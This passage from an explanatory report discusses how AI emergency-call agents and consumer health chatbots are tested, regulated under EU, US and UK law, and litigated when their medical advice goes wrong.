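The rule is strict enough that it would often pause an agent that is just as good as the staff. That seems acceptable because a pause only leads to a review, and call-takers can handle the calls in the meantime. Waiting for a fifth miss would interrupt fewer good agents but leave bad ones running longer.

### Are full trials too slow?

Developers can object that a model may be out of date before testing ends. The AMIE study began in April 2025, changed models halfway through and appeared in March 2026. If a newer version would catch more emergencies, callers also have to use the worse version for as long as testing lasts.

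Making the tests reusable is a better way to save time than relying on benchmarks alone. *MDIA* reports a benchmark result for its own system but warns that such scores can't replace prospective trials led by clinicians. The county's first round might take six months, mostly to collect cases and film staged emergencies. After an update, the county could rerun the second and third stages overnight and replay the recorded calls within days.

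Trials with people also test things that can stay the same when the model is replaced, such as the order of the questions, the transfer to a call-taker and whether anyone reads the summary. The results may not all hold for a new model, because it may phrase its questions differently or talk for longer. Repeating the trial with 20 or 30 residents should reveal an obvious change.

A county can also decline an update, keeping the approved version on the phones and running the new one in the background until its results are good enough. The contract should guarantee this option, since a vendor may otherwise withdraw the old version. If an urgent security fix can't wait, the county can put supervisors back on the line while it retests.

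Public chatbots are harder to withhold until testing is finished because millions of people already use them for health questions. A company could still test each new version on the case bank and with simulated users before release, then give it to a small, randomly chosen share of users and compare how often the old and new versions direct people with likely emergencies to help. This kind of trial can be done quickly enough for monthly updates.

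The objection is strongest for minor changes. Correcting the county courthouse's opening hours shouldn't require 200 residents and 20 days of supervision. But if the county wants the agent to start taking reports of car crashes, it should go back to the hazard list, even if only one line of the agent's instructions changes.

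## What do regulators and emergency services require?

Few of the tests in this staged programme are legal requirements. The European Union has the most specific rules for AI that sorts emergency calls, but they don't apply until December 2027. US medical-device law could cover a chatbot that tells people whether they need an ambulance, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far not applied it to the best-known consumer chatbots.

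### Europe's rules for emergency calls

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under point 5(d) of Annex III, these include AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priority, or triages emergency patients. The European Emergency Number Association (EENA) explains in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* that the Act allows these systems if they meet specific conditions.

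The company that supplies the system must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, document how the system works, keep logs and show that it is accurate enough for its purpose. The company must also design the system so that a person can oversee it, and must monitor it after release and report serious incidents. The emergency centre must assign competent staff to oversee the system, and a public centre must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

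Suppliers of dispatch software can check their own compliance, because biometric systems are the only systems in Annex III of the EU AI Act that may need an outside assessor. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains that under the draft guidelines, human oversight is a condition of compliance and has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Dispatch software can therefore be high-risk even if a call-taker stays in charge.

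These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI covered by product-safety law, such as some medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

A system already in use before the December 2027 date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public dispatch centre could therefore install a cardiac arrest detector in November 2027 and run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before those duties applied. The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, as the software company RAYVN points out in *Emergency Dispatch AI Is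 High-Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026).

### Which systems count?

The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives draft examples for point 5(d).

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Software that sorts calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency and routes responders | Yes |
| Assistant that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency | Yes |
| Software that flags urgent calls still waiting in a queue | Yes |
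| Chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service | Yes |
| Software that transcribes a call and picks out keywords | No |
| Simulator for training responders | No |

Copenhagen's cardiac arrest detector clearly belongs in the second row. The Commission excludes transcription because it helps the call-taker evaluate the call but doesn't do the evaluation. But a transcription error can do as much harm as a missed alert. The two categories are also hard to separate, since a supplier could show "not breathing" in large red letters and still describe the product as transcription.

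It is less clear whether the rule covers a voice agent on a non-emergency line. The agent has to decide which callers have an emergency, which looks like classifying emergency calls. Reading the rule this way fits its purpose better, because a father who "just seems a bit confused" is in the same danger whichever number his son dials. A supplier could still argue that people who ring that line have not made an emergency call.

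General chatbots can also be classified as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the classification depends on how the company presents its product. If the company promotes a chatbot for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the product's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. An emergency centre that repurposes a general chatbot to triage callers can take on the supplier's duties.

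The rules are less clear when somebody at home asks a general chatbot about chest pain. The Commission's chatbot examples for point 5(d) concern medical institutions and crisis services, not members of the public who consult a chatbot on their own. The guidelines are also still a draft, and the final version will not bind the courts. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

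### When software is a medical device in the United States

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional check the reasoning instead of relying mainly on the software.

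A public triage chatbot fails the third condition because its advice goes to the patient. The FDA states that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

A tool that warns a call-taker about a possible cardiac arrest probably wouldn't qualify for an exemption either. The FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions, since the user has no time to check the reasoning, and it lists an alarm for stroke or sepsis as an example of a device. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which it says increases under time pressure. In Copenhagen, however, the alerts hardly changed what call-takers did. Staff may trust a tool too much or too little, so a regulator would need to see how they respond to it.

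The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, if only one option makes medical sense and the software meets the other conditions. The policy covers a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software matters. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA made more than minor changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026) argues that the revision is not a fundamental move towards deregulation. Covington's reading is more convincing for emergency triage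 because urgent decisions remain outside the exemption.

The FDA also updated its policy on wellness products that month, keeping its practice of not regulating low-risk products and clarifying how this applies to modern wearables and software (ArentFox Schiff, *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, 2026). A watch that estimates blood pressure may benefit from this policy, as long as its maker doesn't call it medical-grade. A chatbot that tells someone whether chest pain can wait is much harder to describe as a low-risk wellness product.

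### Why consumer chatbots can still avoid review

A company can keep its chatbot outside these rules by stating that the product has no medical purpose. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that software "simply providing information" doesn't need FDA regulation, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

Even a chatbot that counts as a device might not face review. The FDA lists types of lower-risk software for which it doesn't intend to enforce device rules. The list includes symptom questionnaires that recommend a suitable type of health facility, which is close to triage. It's uncertain whether the list also covers language models, which can give almost any answer. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the January guidance doesn't directly address medical chatbots.

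The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that OpenAI's disclaimer should not settle whether its chatbot is a medical device. The FDA can consider a product's design and how customers use it, as well as the company's claims. Under this argument, if a company knows that people will ask about worrying symptoms and builds no barrier to stop them, answering those questions is part of the product's intended use.

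This argument fits a product named ChatGPT Health better than it fits a general chatbot. OpenAI defended the product against the Mount Sinai test by saying it was built for follow-up questions, which also makes it sound more like a tool for assessing symptoms. But if the argument applied to every chatbot that knowingly answers health questions, nearly all general-purpose models could become medical devices, and the FDA probably couldn't review them all.

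Some companies do seek review. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what the company calls the first medical-device software with a language model that deals directly with patients. Clinicians deploy UpDoc's agents for particular care tasks, so the clearance is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a general-purpose chatbot open to the public.

The FDA has begun to consider what evidence it should ask for on medical devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper suggests assessing them somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Software for patients may need tighter controls because lay people are less likely to spot mistakes, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

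The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). For emergency triage, this would work only if somebody tracked patients' outcomes, because patients who die after following a chatbot's advice to stay at home cannot file complaints. The FDA's paper creates no duties, and comments closed on 19 October.

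### State laws on crisis protocols

State laws deal mainly with suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, publish it, and refer users at risk to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy by AI.

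These protocols would not help someone having a stroke. They could also miss many psychiatric emergencies, since suicide was not the main danger in any of the nine cases that chatbots under-triaged in Weilnhammer and colleagues' test. The referral counts in California's reports won't show how many people at risk got no referral, or how many of those who got one called.

The Petrie-Flom Center counts more than 200 state laws on AI, most of them narrow. Some may not last, because an order President Trump signed in December 2025 authorises the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

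### Britain's safety standards

Whether British medical-device law covers a product also depends on what its maker intends it to do. Software intended for diagnosing or treating patients must meet the device rules, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. But these rules have long placed much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, where makers can declare their own compliance. A general chatbot whose maker disclaims any medical purpose raises the same difficulty as in the United States.

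The NHS in England has two further standards for health software, which are closer to what a triage system needs. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both the manufacturer and the organisation must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

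Two standards are useful because the same software can be safe in one service and dangerous in another. A supplier can show that its agent transfers callers with chest pain, but only the ambulance service can show that someone will answer them. Neither standard protects a person who asks ChatGPT about chest pain at home, because no NHS organisation has deployed it.

### What emergency-call bodies ask for

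In the United States, the main professional standards were written for human call-takers. NENA, the association for 911 professionals, sets the 15-second answering standard. It measures only speed, so a centre could meet it even if the AI agent on its non-emergency line missed emergencies. It also may not protect callers whom the agent transfers, if the phone system treats the transfer as another non-emergency call.

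A joint quality standard from NENA and APCO, the other large American association in the field, recommends that centres review at least 2% of their calls. A 2% sample is reasonable for coaching staff, whose mistakes vary, but too small for finding rare software errors. The hypothetical agent described earlier missed one emergency a day among 1,000 calls. A random 2% sample would include one of those misses about every 50 days.

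CISA's overview of AI in emergency centres is advisory. EENA's members in Europe will have firmer obligations once the AI Act's duties apply. Until then, a centre in the US or Europe can use its contract to require the tests it wants and the right to see every missed emergency the supplier knows about.

### Who is liable when the AI is wrong?

The lawsuits so far mostly concern public chatbots, not agents that answer calls for an emergency service. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI over advice from GPT-4o. He says he asked ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure for months, and that it told him to rest in a recliner and wait for another eight to ten episodes before seeking care (Quartz, 2026). He then had a pulmonary embolism that nearly killed him. He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence (Hansen, *Florida Pastor Sues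 ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*).

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. Its terms also disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers. Winters will probably have to show that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without the advice. That may be hard to prove in general, because participants in the Oxford experiment who had no chatbot also tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. Repeated instructions to stay at home would be much better evidence than a vague answer.

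Two other cases make different claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) covers a family who blame ChatGPT's advice on mixing drugs for their son's overdose. Florida's lawsuit alleges deceptive marketing, claiming that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). If that approach succeeds, a state could act without proving what a particular patient would have done otherwise. All of these are allegations and don't yet show how courts will rule.

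In a lawsuit over a call agent, the likely defendants are the county and the company that supplied the software. Many US states protect 911 centres from lawsuits over ordinary negligence, but often not over gross negligence. That protection may or may not cover the supplier, depending on the wording of each state's law. The contract between the county and the supplier can decide which of them pays.

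An organisation is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a wrong fare is much less serious than a missed stroke, but the same reasoning would apply easily to a county's voice agent.

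The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may soon give European patients a simpler route to compensation. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### Where the rules fall short of the tests

The duties in these laws often imply the tests that researchers recommend, but lack the detail that would make those tests demanding.

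| Recommended test | Nearest rule or proposal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of hazards and safeguards | EU risk management, NHS hazard log | Which hazards every triage system must cover |
| Case bank of emergencies | EU accuracy duty, FDA discussion paper | How many misses are too many |
| Trial with lay users | FDA discussion paper | Whether users must describe the problem in their own words |
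| Silent running on real calls | EU provisions on real-world testing | Whether a centre has to do it at all |
| Retest after every update | EU rules on significant design changes | Whether a new model behind the same agent counts |
| Follow-up of closed calls | EU monitoring duty, NENA and APCO call reviews | Whether anyone must find out what happened to the caller |

The second row matters most because a supplier can document its accuracy thoroughly and still miss 5% of emergencies, and a regulator with no agreed limit would have little basis for objecting. A regulator could start with a limit for calls about someone who is unconscious and not breathing normally, where a fixed limit is easiest to defend.

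### Lighter rules or stricter ones?

Supporters of lighter rules argue that regulatory review delays useful products and keeps them expensive. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) cites an estimate that AI could save 5–10% of US health spending. That estimate covers all uses of AI in health care, so it shows little about triage chatbots.

A better argument is that the law could discourage the improvements chatbots need. Free the People's *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA* points out that the law depends on what a company intends, so a company that improves its chatbot's medical ability takes on legal risk. For example, Hua and colleagues tested an instruction to ask questions before advising, but a chatbot that questions patients and then assigns a level of care looks more like a medical device than one that offers general information and a disclaimer.

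The Petrie-Flom Center argues for stricter rules. People who can't easily afford a doctor have the strongest reason to believe a chatbot's reassurance that nothing is wrong, and they have little means of checking it. A disclaimer doesn't help them, because it transfers the risk to the people least able to judge it. However, they would also lose the most if regulation removed the chatbot and left them with no other source of advice.

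Regulators could reduce this conflict by letting companies' software ask about danger signs and send people to emergency care without device review. They would require evidence from trials with real users for software that tells a person with symptoms that they can safely wait. Developers would then no longer have a legal reason to leave out the question about whether the headache came on suddenly. Over-triage would still have drawbacks, so companies should have to measure it.

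A reporting rule for county voice agents would be cheaper than approval before launch and could start sooner. Suppliers would have to publish missed emergencies, late transfers and abandoned calls alongside the share of calls resolved, using the same definitions in every county. Before signing a contract, a small centre that can't collect 300 emergencies of its own could see how the same agent had performed elsewhere.
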